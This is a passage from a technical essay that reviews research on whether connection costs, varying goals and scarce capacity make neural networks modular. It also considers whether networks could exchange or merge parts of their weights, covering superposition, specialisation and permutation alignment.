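where ε is small, so accuracy matters much more than the size of the weights. The first goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). Call the weights that feed the first output a and b. Any pair with a + b = 1 gets the answer right, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is a = b = ½. The second output works the same way, so the fittest network mixes both inputs into both outputs.

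The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The first output then requires a − b = 1, and the solution with the smallest weights is a = ½ and b = −½, which again mixes the two inputs. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both goals' equations, and with those weights each output depends only on its own input. When the goals alternate, the weights move towards one line of solutions and then towards the other, until they reach the point where the lines cross.

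The same geometry explains the speedup. With one goal, the error is zero all along the line a + b = 1, so only the tiny cost term moves the weights along it, and the time needed grows as 1/ε. Switching between the two goals removes this flat direction. If ε is 0.01 and the goals switch very quickly, the slowest part of the approach to the solution becomes about 100 times faster.

Very fast switching in this model is equivalent to averaging the two goals, which amounts to training on both at once. So modularity in the model depends on having enough different demands to rule out non-modular solutions, even if the goals don't change over time. Training on varied data might impose enough of these demands without anyone switching the goals.

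The cost term also works against modularity here, because the squared weights sum to 1 in the tangled solution and 2 in the modular one. A cost based on the number of nonzero weights would instead favor the modular network, which has two to the tangled network's four. The two tangled solutions, [½ ½; ½ ½] and [½ −½; −½ ½], are the same matrices that cleanly separated the maze signal from the weather signal in the decomposition example. They count as tangled here only because each neuron is supposed to carry its own signal.

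There is some evidence from nature. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) found that bacteria from more changeable environments have more modular metabolisms. This is a correlation, though, and Clune and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in modular ways, or whether they do so often enough to produce modularity.

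Other simulations suggest that the effect is fragile. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose targets alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes were involved in the host-parasite interaction. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) reported increased modularity in a similar model, but its networks had to produce several patterns of gene activity under different conditions without any change in their genes. Modules helped these networks gain new patterns without disrupting old ones.

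The trading agents are closer to the second situation. An agent with four skills has to keep all four working at once, and a skill it takes from a neighbour mustn't damage the other three. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* uses the same kind of gene network and reports that selecting for a second pattern increases modularity more in networks that start with fewer connections.

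### A cost on every connection

Clune and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, that modules might be a by-product of selection for less wiring, even in an environment that never changes. Natural selection favours brains with less wiring because connections have to be built, maintained and powered.

They tested this on the eight-pixel task. Each network received all 256 possible patterns and had to output whether there was a target on both sides. It had up to 14 neurons in three hidden layers, and each connection was either absent or had a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2. Each run started with 1,000 random networks and lasted 25,000 generations. They did 50 runs without a connection cost and 50 with one. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections, with the neurons placed to minimize that sum. They took the cost into account in selection only 25% of the time, because performing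 well matters more to an animal than keeping connections short.

| Result after 25,000 generations, from Clune and colleagues | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of patterns judged correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Runs in which the most modular split puts left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron that solves the left half and another that solves the right half | 0% | 39% |

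The last row is the best evidence of functional specialisation, because it concerns what individual neurons compute. It also shows that most runs with a connection cost did not produce a perfect neuron for each half, even on a task designed to split in two.

The modular networks also adapted faster. The team took networks that had solved the task perfectly and changed the goal from "both sides" to "either side". Networks evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to solve the new task perfectly, while the others needed 65. For the opposite change, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

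Several controls make the result more convincing. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, so the physical layout was not essential. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove connections than to add them did not produce modules, and neither did giving the networks a meaningless second objective. But the connection cost also increased Q on a task with no natural parts, detecting whether any four of the eight pixels were on, though by less than on the divisible task.

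The modular networks' better scores are encouraging for the trading argument, which is weaker the more modularity hurts performance. Clune and colleagues accepted that the best possible tangled design usually beats the best possible modular one, but evolution doesn't find the best possible design, and networks with fewer connections are easier to improve. To collect 50 perfect networks for the first adaptation test, the team needed 110 runs with the connection cost and 320 without it. The invented agents' 3% penalty for having separate parts might therefore be smaller in practice, or even negative, if modular agents are also easier to train.

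When goals switched at the right rate, varying them produced about as much modularity as a connection cost did in a fixed environment, and combining the two produced more than either alone. When goals changed too slowly, their effect weakened and the connection cost produced more modularity.

### Learning a second skill without losing the first

The retina networks could not learn during their lives. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, asked whether a connection cost would also help networks that do learn, particularly by reducing catastrophic forgetting. A network forgets in this way when training on a new skill changes weights that an old skill relied on. An agent that takes over a neighbour's weights runs a similar risk.

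They simulated an animal that sees four kinds of food in summer and four others in winter. In each season two kinds are nutritious and two are poisonous, and the animal has to find out which by eating them. A season lasts five days and a life lasts three years, so an animal that remembers what it learned last summer has an advantage when summer returns. The poisonous foods change from one lifetime to the next, so animals can't evolve to know them from birth.

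Some neurons in these networks controlled how quickly other neurons' connections learned. The change in a connection from neuron j to neuron i was

Δw = η × m × aᵢ × aⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of the two neurons, η is a constant and m is the signal from the controlling neurons. When m is zero, nothing changes. In principle a network could keep its winter knowledge safe by switching off learning in the part that holds it.

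The team ran each version 100 times, evolving 400 networks over 20,000 generations. An animal that ate everything or nothing scored 0.5, and a perfect one scored 1. The median score was 0.94 with a connection cost and 0.78 without. The networks with the cost learned more and forgot a smaller percentage of what they had learned.

To see whether memory explained the difference, Ellefsen and colleagues evolved more networks and reset their learned connections to random values at every change of season. Networks with and without the connection cost now both scored 0.91, and the cost gave no significant advantage when there was nothing to remember. The networks without it did much better than before, apparently because old knowledge had been hindering them.

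This fits the idea that separate parts protect old skills, but the evidence for separate parts is thinner than the evidence for better memory. The team counted splits between the reward signals and the food inputs, not between summer and winter, and found them in 31% of the runs with a connection cost and 4% of those without. In the other 69% of the runs with a cost, median Q was only 0.25, against 0.20 for the networks that evolved without one. The networks with a cost also had fewer connections, a median of 35.5 against 82, and performance correlated more strongly with having few connections than with modularity. The team admitted that sparsity itself might have reduced the forgetting.

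The pressure to reduce the cost also had to be moderate. In the main runs, the cost counted in selection 75% of the time. When it always counted, the networks had too little wiring and did worse than networks evolved without any cost.

### Attempts to repeat the results

*Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) collects the posts of a project that tried to find out when selection produces modules in any kind of learned system. The project began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a mentored research programme. Wentworth mentored the team, which included Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on parameter decomposition.

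They started with a theoretical account of varying goals, which defines a change of goal as modular if one network does well on the first goal, another does well on the second, and the two networks differ only inside one module. If that module holds a tenth of the weights, a search starting from the first network has a tenth as many dimensions to explore. A reader pointed out that this definition is too broad. Large networks often have many more weights than they need, so almost any two goals would qualify if one could change only the tenth of the weights that affect the output.

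Then they tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's experiment with neural networks, and mostly failed. Their networks came out tangled whether the goals varied or not, under many mutation rates, population sizes and methods of selection. However, they used a simpler method of choosing parents than the original experiment, and they didn't attempt the logic circuits. Clune and colleagues had also evolved modules in a very similar task by varying the goals, though only when the goals changed at certain rates. So the failure doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the effect depends on details that shouldn't matter to a robust explanation of modularity.

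The team's own explanation was that two alternating goals are too predictable. Evolution can find a non-modular network that turns from an AND network into an OR network after one or two mutations, and selection will favour it over a modular network that needs more mutations. Modules should help more with changes that are new to the network. The team proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set of goals that share subproblems, without repeating any.

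A reader of their posts tried something similar with ordinary training. The network saw two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. One version was trained to output x + y. The other was trained to output ax + by, with a and b changing every ten passes through the data, and finished with ten passes on x + y. The reader then swapped one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed relative to its size. If separate parts handle the two digits, much of the activity should stay the same. The average change was 0.68 for the fixed goal and 0.55 for the varying ones, over about four runs of each.

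That is weak evidence, since there were few runs and some networks with varying goals failed to learn at all. The measure could also drop for reasons unrelated to modules, such as the network becoming less sensitive to its input. The reader wasn't satisfied with it either. But the result is in the predicted direction, and the network was trained on errors, as modern ones are.

By contrast, the team had little doubt that connection costs promote modularity, but doubted that they were the whole explanation. One commenter on the project argued that organs exist largely because materials and signals take time to travel, and that if a body could teleport oxygen to every cell, its wiring diagram might not look modular at all. A network on a computer has something like teleportation, because a link between distant neurons takes no more resources than a link between close ones. Trading would bring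 back some of this constraint, since weights have to travel through a limited channel between agents, but the channel does not affect the connections inside an agent that never trades.

### Modules from a gradient and local competition

In all of these experiments, selection had to find the modules connection by connection. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a mathematical model from Ila Fiete's group at MIT, which suggests that development can produce much of the modular structure. In the model, called peak selection, sharp modules form when a smooth gradient combines with competition between neighbours. The group applied it to grid cells, which fire in a repeating triangular pattern as an animal moves around. Grid cells come in distinct modules, each of which maps space at its own scale, and nobody knows how these form.

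Roughly, the properties of the cells vary gradually along one dimension of the brain, which on its own would make their scale vary gradually too. But neighbouring cells also compete, and their interactions make only certain scales stable. A long run of neighbours therefore settles on one of these scales, until the cell properties have changed enough for the next scale to replace it. The boundary is sharp even though no gene or cell property changes abruptly there. The number of modules also stays the same when the system grows, so the same rules could work in a mouse and a human.

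If the model is right, a genome doesn't need to store a plan of each module, which would help agents that are short of storage. But the grid-cell modules all do the same job at different scales, while the trading agents need modules for different jobs. The model also requires a physical layout with neighbours and a gradient, which most artificial networks lack. The model is a reason to think that modules can be specified with little information, but not that trade would produce them.

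### Selection on individuals and selection on lineages

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides explanations of modularity into those in which modules give an advantage and those in which they are a side effect. For the trading argument, it matters just as much whether the advantage goes to the individual or only to its descendants.

Under a connection cost, a network with less wiring scores better in the generation in which it appears. But a network that could adjust to a new goal in 3 generations instead of 65 has no advantage until the goal changes, so selection for adaptability is indirect. Clune and colleagues doubted that such indirect selection is strong enough to explain the modularity of living things. They also noted that it can't begin until there is already enough modularity to speed up adaptation, and suggested that connection costs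 might supply that initial modularity.

Suppose half of a population of 1,000 agents is modular, and that modular agents leave 1% fewer copies per generation than the others while the environment is stable. After 500 generations, only six or seven modular agents remain. If the environment then changes and non-modular agents leave 10% fewer copies for the 62 extra generations they need to adapt, modular agents recover to about four fifths of the population. Modularity then has a large long-term advantage, but only if the last few modular agents haven't already died out by chance. If the environment stays stable for 2,000 generations, they will almost certainly have disappeared.

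Trading can bring the advantage much sooner. An agent that needs a new skill every ten days and can install one in a day benefits many times in its own life, so selection on individual performance is enough. Ellefsen's task was similar because the seasons changed several times within each life and an animal's score included how well it coped. Constant weight sharing, which is the commenter's condition, therefore both increases the benefit and allows selection to work through individual performance. If exchanges were rare, the argument would have to rely on selection between lineages, which is slower and easier to disrupt.

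This argument works best for the agent that receives the weights. An agent with separate parts benefits because it can replace one skill without damaging the others. Having separate parts also makes its skills easier for other agents to copy, which partly explains why any agent would be a good donor. The argument explains labels less well. An agent may need some internal way to tell its skills apart, but only its neighbours benefit if the labels mean the same thing to every agent. Explaining common labels and compatible internal codes probably still requires selection between teams or lineages.

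### From dozens of neurons to billions of weights

Clune's retina networks had room for 106 weights, while the language models that Han and colleagues studied have at least 24 billion. Size alone could make a network more or less modular. The AI Safety Camp team wondered whether modularity increases with the number of weights, because a finely balanced non-modular solution becomes harder to find when every weight can interfere with every other. A hundred weights form about 5,000 pairs, and a billion form about 500 million billion. This would explain why tiny evolved networks are not modular while animals and some large networks have modules. One member objected that training uses only the total error, so if one part works well and another badly, training may alter the good part to make up for the bad one.

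The pattern they wanted to explain is also uncertain. The team reported that when Filan's group repeated its experiments on trained networks with a different measure of modularity, the networks were no more modular than expected by chance.

How weights change may matter more than how many there are. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random amount to a connection with mutations that multiply it by a random factor. Under modular goals, only the multiplying mutations led to modular structure. Multiplying a weight of 0.01 by 1.5 gives just 0.015, so connections that have nearly vanished tend to stay weak, whereas adding a random amount can restore them in one step.

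Deep networks may behave somewhat like the favourable, multiplying kind, even though gradient descent adds its steps. When a signal passes through two weights in a row, the slope of the loss for the first is multiplied by the second, so a path on which both are near zero changes very slowly. The 2009 model also follows the slope of the fitness, much as gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and it still becomes modular. However, it has only one layer, and only one set of weights satisfies both of its goals. A large network has a huge number of equally good solutions, and varied goals may not rule out the tangled ones. Early evidence on connection costs in trained networks was mixed. Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 experiment in which penalising long connections produced modules, and a later failure to reproduce this with other learning algorithms.

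The small tasks were also unusually easy to divide. The left and right pixels had separate inputs, and so did the summer and winter foods. Ellefsen and colleagues wrote that tasks with shared inputs still needed testing. A language model receives every subject through the same stream of text, so its inputs aren't separated by skill. A retina network can also reach a perfect score on all 256 patterns and then lose connections without losing accuracy, but a model that predicts text never reaches a perfect score, so removing any connection may make its predictions worse.

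The experiments are more useful as evidence that selection can produce modules than as a guide to how strong the pressure must be in a large network. They also did not test the storage shortage the commenter had in mind. A limit on stored weights resembles a cost on connections, and Clune's modular networks did have fewer connections than the tangled ones. But Kashtan and Alon's modular circuit needed 11 gates and the tangled one needed ten, so a limit of ten gates would have ruled out the modular circuit.

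## Does scarce capacity separate functions or mix them?

A network can run short of neurons, links between its parts, energy or storage for its weights, and these shortages may have different effects. The commenter assumed that scarce capacity favours separate parts, but it also rewards compression. The invented agents could compress in two ways, by sharing a common part between skills or by using the same neurons and weights for unrelated skills.

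### Five features in two dimensions

The best-studied way of reusing neurons is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or a mention of music in a text. Two neurons produce two numbers, which we can plot as a point on a sheet of paper. A network can represent a feature as a direction on that sheet. Only two directions on the sheet can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

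Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and recover them. It computes

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of five feature values, h holds the two stored numbers and x′ is the reconstruction. Each feature has its own column in the matrix W, which gives its direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, and b is a list of constants. Each feature was zero in a set share of the examples and had a random value between 0 and 1 in the rest. Some features counted for more than others in the loss.

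When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

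Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, measured from the centre. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbours overlap by about 0.31. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, the network's readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two on the far side. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. A slightly negative b also reduces the 0.31 readings. It lowers the correct reading too, but the trained networks had slightly longer directions, which made up for this.

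We can see why this helps by adding up the squared errors. Suppose all five features matter equally, each appears once on its own with the value 1, all stored directions have length 1, and b is zero.

| Arrangement | Total error without ReLU | Total error with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 5 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

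Without ReLU, the best choice is to drop three features. With it, overlapping is much better than dropping.

These sums assume that features appear one at a time. If two neighbours are present together, each adds 0.31 to the other's reading, and two features on opposite sides partly cancel out. How often features overlap in this way depends on how common they are. With five independent features that are each present 10% of the time, 80% of the examples that contain any feature contain exactly one. If each is present half of the time, only 16% do. Rare features seldom appear together, so making them share capacity causes little error, while a dropped feature causes an error every time it appears.

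Directions don't have to line up with neurons, but applying ReLU to the stored numbers encourages them to. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a network with ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half of the time, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several. Once features were present 4% of the time or less, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, every neuron helps represent four features.

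Elhage and colleagues found that features which never occur together tend to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions, while features that always occur together tend to settle at right angles. This counts against the trading argument, because an agent with four skills uses each only some of the time and seldom needs two at once. In one experiment, a network with ten dimensions was given 20 features in two sets of ten, and the features in each set always appeared together. Features within a set had almost no overlap, but ten directions at right angles fill a ten-dimensional space, so both sets used all ten dimensions.

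If one set belongs to the maze skill and the other to the weather skill, there is little mixing within each skill, but the two skills share the same neurons. A shortage of neurons then causes the most mixing between skills, which are the parts an agent would want to separate. However, these networks only store numbers and read them back, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

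### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the early experiments used features that occur independently, which makes overlap a source of error to filter out. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used real text instead. They recorded which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, then trained the same kind of network to compress and restore the record. Overlap can help here because some words tend to appear together. A text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so if "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", the network is often right.

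With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when the team added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The team estimates that the squared weights must add up to roughly the number of features to filter out overlap, but only to about the number of dimensions to exploit correlations. The second total is far smaller in a tight network.

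Groups of related features seem more like modules. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a case in which the features of a hand game share one set of dimensions and the features of a coin share another, orthogonal set. An agent could remove a skill that had its own dimensions. But this separation requires enough dimensions for every skill, and the word clusters are groups of similar directions, which may all use the same neurons.

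The network may not represent some features at all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version in which all features matter equally. The represented features can stay at right angles if there are no more of them than dimensions. Beyond that they have to overlap, and the network may still leave some features out. In similar small models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that more frequent features tend to be better represented. If every agent in a population faced the same mix of problems, they might all drop the same rare skills, leaving nobody to trade them. The commenter's arrangement therefore needs agents with different histories.

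Scarcity can also remove duplicate solutions. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues trained networks to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. A network can do this by arranging the numbers in a circle, using any of many step sizes. Traces of all these circles are present at the start of training, but only a few remain by the end, and fewer remain in a network with less internal space. This gives researchers fewer mechanisms to study, although it doesn't separate one skill from another.

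Packing also has limits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing with features can take more room than storing them. For some families of simple yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more neurons per layer to compute every task than a single layer needs to store the answers. For a single linear map to read back every combination of features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features present at once. More elaborate reading methods need a width only roughly proportional to that number, but the next layer can read features only through a linear map followed by a simple function.

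Shi and colleagues also point out that a neuron can respond to several features without any superposition. For example, the toy network whose two middle neurons carried s + t and s − t had as many neurons as signals. Extra capacity would not necessarily have separated its signals, so mixed neurons don't prove that capacity is scarce.

### Two compartments and one bit

In the experiments on superposition, features could form anywhere in the network. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) instead divided each network into two halves in advance and tested whether the halves took on different functions. Every neuron connects to all the others in its own half, and a fraction p of the possible links joins the halves in each direction. The halves are recurrent, so they process their input over several steps and can exchange signals between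 steps.

In the basic version, each half of the network receives one handwritten digit. The network has to name one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they are both odd, both even or one of each. The task divides neatly because each half can recognise its own digit and send the other half only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

For this wiring, the modularity score is

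Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

It is 0 when every link exists and approaches 0.5 as the links between the halves disappear.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. First, they froze the trained network and trained a separate classifier to read each digit from the activity of one half. Second, they trained a classifier on both halves together, then blanked out one half to see which digit the classifier could no longer recognise. Third, they held one digit fixed, changed the other and checked how similar each half's activity remained.

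Each measure gives each half a score for each digit, scaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is the maximum. A half's specialisation is the difference between its two scores, and the network's specialisation is high if the halves specialise in different digits. Suppose a classifier reads a half's own digit correctly 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time, where guessing would be correct 10% of the time. The half's scores are then 0.94 and 0.50. If the other half has the same scores with the digits swapped, the network's specialisation is 0.44.

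With 25 neurons in each half, all three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, a level researchers would normally consider very modular. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. So structural modularity did not guarantee distinct functions, even on a task designed to divide in two.

The formula for Q makes this less surprising. When Q is 0.4, p is one ninth, so about 69 of the 625 possible links in each direction are still there to carry a one-bit message. Q is 0.49 with six links and 0.498 with one. Nearly all the variation that matters on this task falls in the top fifth of the scale, so some of the mismatch may come from the measure. Béna and Goodman accepted that Q might not be the best measure.

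Specialisation also came with poor performance. According to the 2024 preprint of the paper, networks with very few links between the halves were right only about 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. Chance is presumably that high because a network that recognises both digits but guesses which one to name will be right at least half of the time.

Béna and Goodman then varied the size of the halves, the number of links between them, how often the two digits matched, and the routes into and out of the network:

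- When each half saw only its own digit, the number of links between the halves had the largest effect.
- When both halves saw both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on size. It appeared once a half had too few neurons to recognise both digits alone.
- When the two digits usually matched, the halves did not specialise, since knowing one digit mostly gave away the other.
- Specialisation increased when the halves read letters from two different sets, or when their output had to pass through a layer of five neurons.

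Specialisation also changed while the network was running. In densely linked networks, it fell as soon as the halves began to communicate, and it kept falling when the images were noisy. An agent that copied one half might therefore get a part that depends on signals from the other half.

Scarcity favours separate functions in the version where both halves receive both digits, which is the version most like a shortage of storage. The built-in boundary probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the superposition experiments. A half that is too small to handle both digits can get help only through the links that Béna and Goodman left in place, so dividing the work improves performance. Elhage's networks had no boundary, and overlapping features took less capacity than separating them. Béna and Goodman's networks also received both digits in every example, whereas overlap works best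 for rare features. The commenter's agents start without boundaries, so a shortage of weights would have to create the compartments before it could give them different functions.

### A limit on energy

Active neurons use energy, which gives brains another reason to economise. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when this makes neurons specialise. In their model, a layer of neurons encodes several quantities, called sources, and a linear readout has to recover them perfectly. Activity can't be negative. Subject to those conditions, the best network is the one that minimises

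average of (sum of squared activities) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

If two uncorrelated sources, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1 and average zero, a neuron that carries only one of them needs an added constant of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. A mixed neuron that carries s₁ + s₂ needs a constant that offsets the sum's lowest value. The rest of the energy is the same whether the neurons are separate or mixed, so only the squares of the constants matter.

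If both sources sometimes reach −1 together, the mixed neuron needs a constant of 2. Its penalty is then 2² = 4, while the separate neurons have a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's penalty is only 1.2² = 1.44, which is lower than that of the separate neurons.

For two sources in general, separate neurons are optimal if and only if

(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × (covariance of s₁ and s₂) > (w₁ × lowest s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest s₂)²

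for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. The formula measures each source from its average, with the sign chosen so that the lowest value is no further from the average than the highest. The strength of the weight penalty, λ, drops out.

Even correlated sources can get separate neurons if all the extreme combinations occur from time to time. In one test, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate to mixed.

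The same pattern appeared in networks that the theorem doesn't cover. One such network took an image with a single lit pixel and output the pixel's region and its position within that region. Different neurons handled the two answers when the network had the energy penalties and non-negative activity, but not without these constraints. Removing the extreme combinations of the two answers from the training data led to neurons that handled both, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not.

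Another network tracked a simulated animal's position and its displacement from a reward. When the reward was always in one of two fixed places, neurons mixed the two kinds of information. When some rooms had rewards in random places, different neurons carried each kind. Varied experience therefore favored separation, as it did in some of the evolved networks.

The theorem describes a network with limited energy, but it assumes that the layer has more neurons than sources, which rules out the crowding behind superposition. Its assumption of perfect recovery is also strong. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very rare combinations stopped affecting the result.

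For skills that an agent never uses together, limiting energy use favours neither separate nor mixed neurons. Suppose one signal is 1 during mazes, another is 1 during weather forecasts, and both are otherwise 0. A neuron that responds to either signal has the same average squared activity, and so uses the same energy, as two separate neurons combined. Separate neurons would save energy only if both signals were sometimes on at once, because the mixed neuron's activity would then reach 2 and its squared activity 4, compared with a total of 2 for the separate neurons. A shortage of neurons, however, favours packing the skills together.

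### Sharing a routine between tasks

Different tasks often share steps, such as holding a number in memory for a moment. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo reported in 2024 that recurrent networks trained on many tasks use "shared dynamical motifs", patterns of activity that recur across tasks. If so, the natural parts of such a network correspond to shared steps rather than whole tasks.

That could suit a researcher, because working out one routine would explain part of several tasks. It is less convenient for an agent acquiring a neighbour's maze skill, which would have to take every routine the skill uses or already have compatible ones. The labels would also have to describe routines, and "holds a number for a moment" is harder to recognise from outside than "solves mazes".

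Ordinary training doesn't always lead networks to share resources. The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained learned two adders when one would have been enough. Béna and Goodman suggest that networks are under no pressure to share or reuse resources when these are abundant, so scarcity might cause sharing.

Neurons can also mix independent tasks. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks with two independent memory channels developed mixed neurons unless the training objective also reduced the information shared between two groups of neurons.

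### Bytes are a different kind of limit

The effect of scarcity depends on what is scarce and on what the network already looks like.

| What is scarce | Usual effect | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, with no built-in compartments | Mixing | Features are rare or never occur together |
| Neurons, with compartments in place | Separation | No compartment can do the whole job |
| Links between compartments | Separation | Very few links remain |
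| Energy for activity | Separation | There are neurons to spare, and extreme combinations occur |

None of these experiments limited how many bytes an agent has for its weights, which is the limit the commenter had in mind. A limit on neurons is a poor substitute, because weights take up nearly all of a network's storage.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with two layers of 1,000 neurons, has only 100,000 bytes for the weights between them, which is enough for 100,000 weights at 8 bits each. It could use ten separate blocks that each join 100 neurons to 100 others, or two fully connected layers of 316 neurons, which need almost the same number of weights. The blocks provide about three times as many neurons, so features need to overlap less, but signals in different blocks can't interact. That may not matter for tasks as unrelated as mazes and weather. A byte limit could therefore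 favour separate parts where a limit on neurons would favour mixing.

Blocks also take less information to describe than randomly scattered links. If the agent scattered its 100,000 links among the million possible positions, it would need at least about 470,000 bits to record where they were, on top of the 800,000 for the weights. Ten regular blocks need almost no such record. But any other regular pattern would save as much, and Béna and Goodman's networks show that blocks in the wiring need not have distinct jobs.

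An agent could also save bytes by storing each number less precisely. Dorrell and colleagues ran a related test on an image network, restricting its internal units to certain values and heavily penalising large weights during training. As in the other tests, units mixed different properties of the image most when extreme combinations of those properties were missing. But restricting the values of a network's units doesn't reduce the bytes needed to store its weights.

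Byte limits also reward agents for storing common routines once, which makes skills depend on shared parts again. If the maze and weather skills need mostly the same routines, ten isolated blocks would waste space on ten copies of them. The case for separate parts is therefore strongest when skills have little in common and little need to interact.

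## Can networks usefully exchange parts of their weights?

Suppose an agent does end up with its maze skill in a separate block. Its neighbours benefit only if the block still works after they copy it. It may not, because the effect of a weight depends on what its input neuron represents, and this can differ between two networks that behave identically.

Suppose two small networks both compute x − y. Each has two hidden neurons, which pass on what they receive unchanged, and one output neuron.

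| Network | Hidden neurons carry | Output weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x and y | 1 and −1 | x − y |
| B | y and x | −1 and 1 | x − y |
| Average of A and B | (x + y)/2 and (x + y)/2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| A's first layer with B's output layer | x and y | −1 and 1 | y − x |

Both parents work perfectly, but their average outputs zero for every input, and the transplant always gets the sign wrong. Swapping B's two hidden neurons, along with their weights, gives B exactly the same weights as A, so any average or transplant then works.

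The same thing happens in real networks. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) recounts a 2022 finding that a network and a randomly reordered copy compute the same function but can rarely be blended without a large loss of performance.

### Lining up the neurons

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their weights, never changes what a network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate that a modest network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3,498 equivalent orderings. Training from a random start arrives at one of them by chance. The team wanted to know whether two independently trained networks could be merged if a program first matched their neuron orderings.

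They tried three methods of pairing up neurons. The first runs both networks on the same examples and pairs neurons that respond alike. The second pairs neurons with similar weights, without using examples. The best order for the neurons in one layer depends on the order in the layers around it, so no known program can find the best pairing for a whole network in reasonable time. Their program finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then moves on to another layer and repeats until nothing changes, which takes seconds or minutes. The third method searches for the ordering that gives the merged network the lowest loss. It works best but takes by far the most computation.

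To test a merger, they moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and recorded how high the loss rose on the way:

barrier = highest value of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½[L(A) + L(B)], for λ between 0 and 1

When the barrier is zero, no blend of the two networks has a higher loss than the parents' average. After alignment, the barrier disappeared for small networks that classify digits and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. It fell by 67% on ImageNet. A barrier remained between ResNets of ordinary width.

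Merging also combined some of what the parent networks had learned. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one network on 80% of the images from half of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and 20% of the images from the other half, and trained a second network on the remaining images. The merged network had a lower loss across all the classes than either parent, but not a higher accuracy. It did worse than averaging the two parents' outputs, which needs twice the storage.

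The dependence on width is a problem for agents with little storage. ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its normal width, which multiplies the number of weights by about 1,000. At such widths the networks may not need aligning. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) averaged pairs of these wide ResNets without aligning them and lost only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aligning them by their weights first gave a loss of 5.1 points, although both figures varied a lot between pairs.

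Their explanation is that a wide network uses only a few of its available directions. When a layer of the averaged network multiplies averaged weights by averaged signals, the result contains four products. Two pair a network's weights with its own signals, and the other two pair one network's weights with the other's signals. If the mismatched products are close to zero, the averaged network carries out both computations side by side, and its output resembles a vote between the two original networks. This requires unused directions, which a crowded network lacks. The experiments used only small image sets, so they don't establish what happens in larger models, but the pattern suggests that scarce storage makes whole networks harder to merge.

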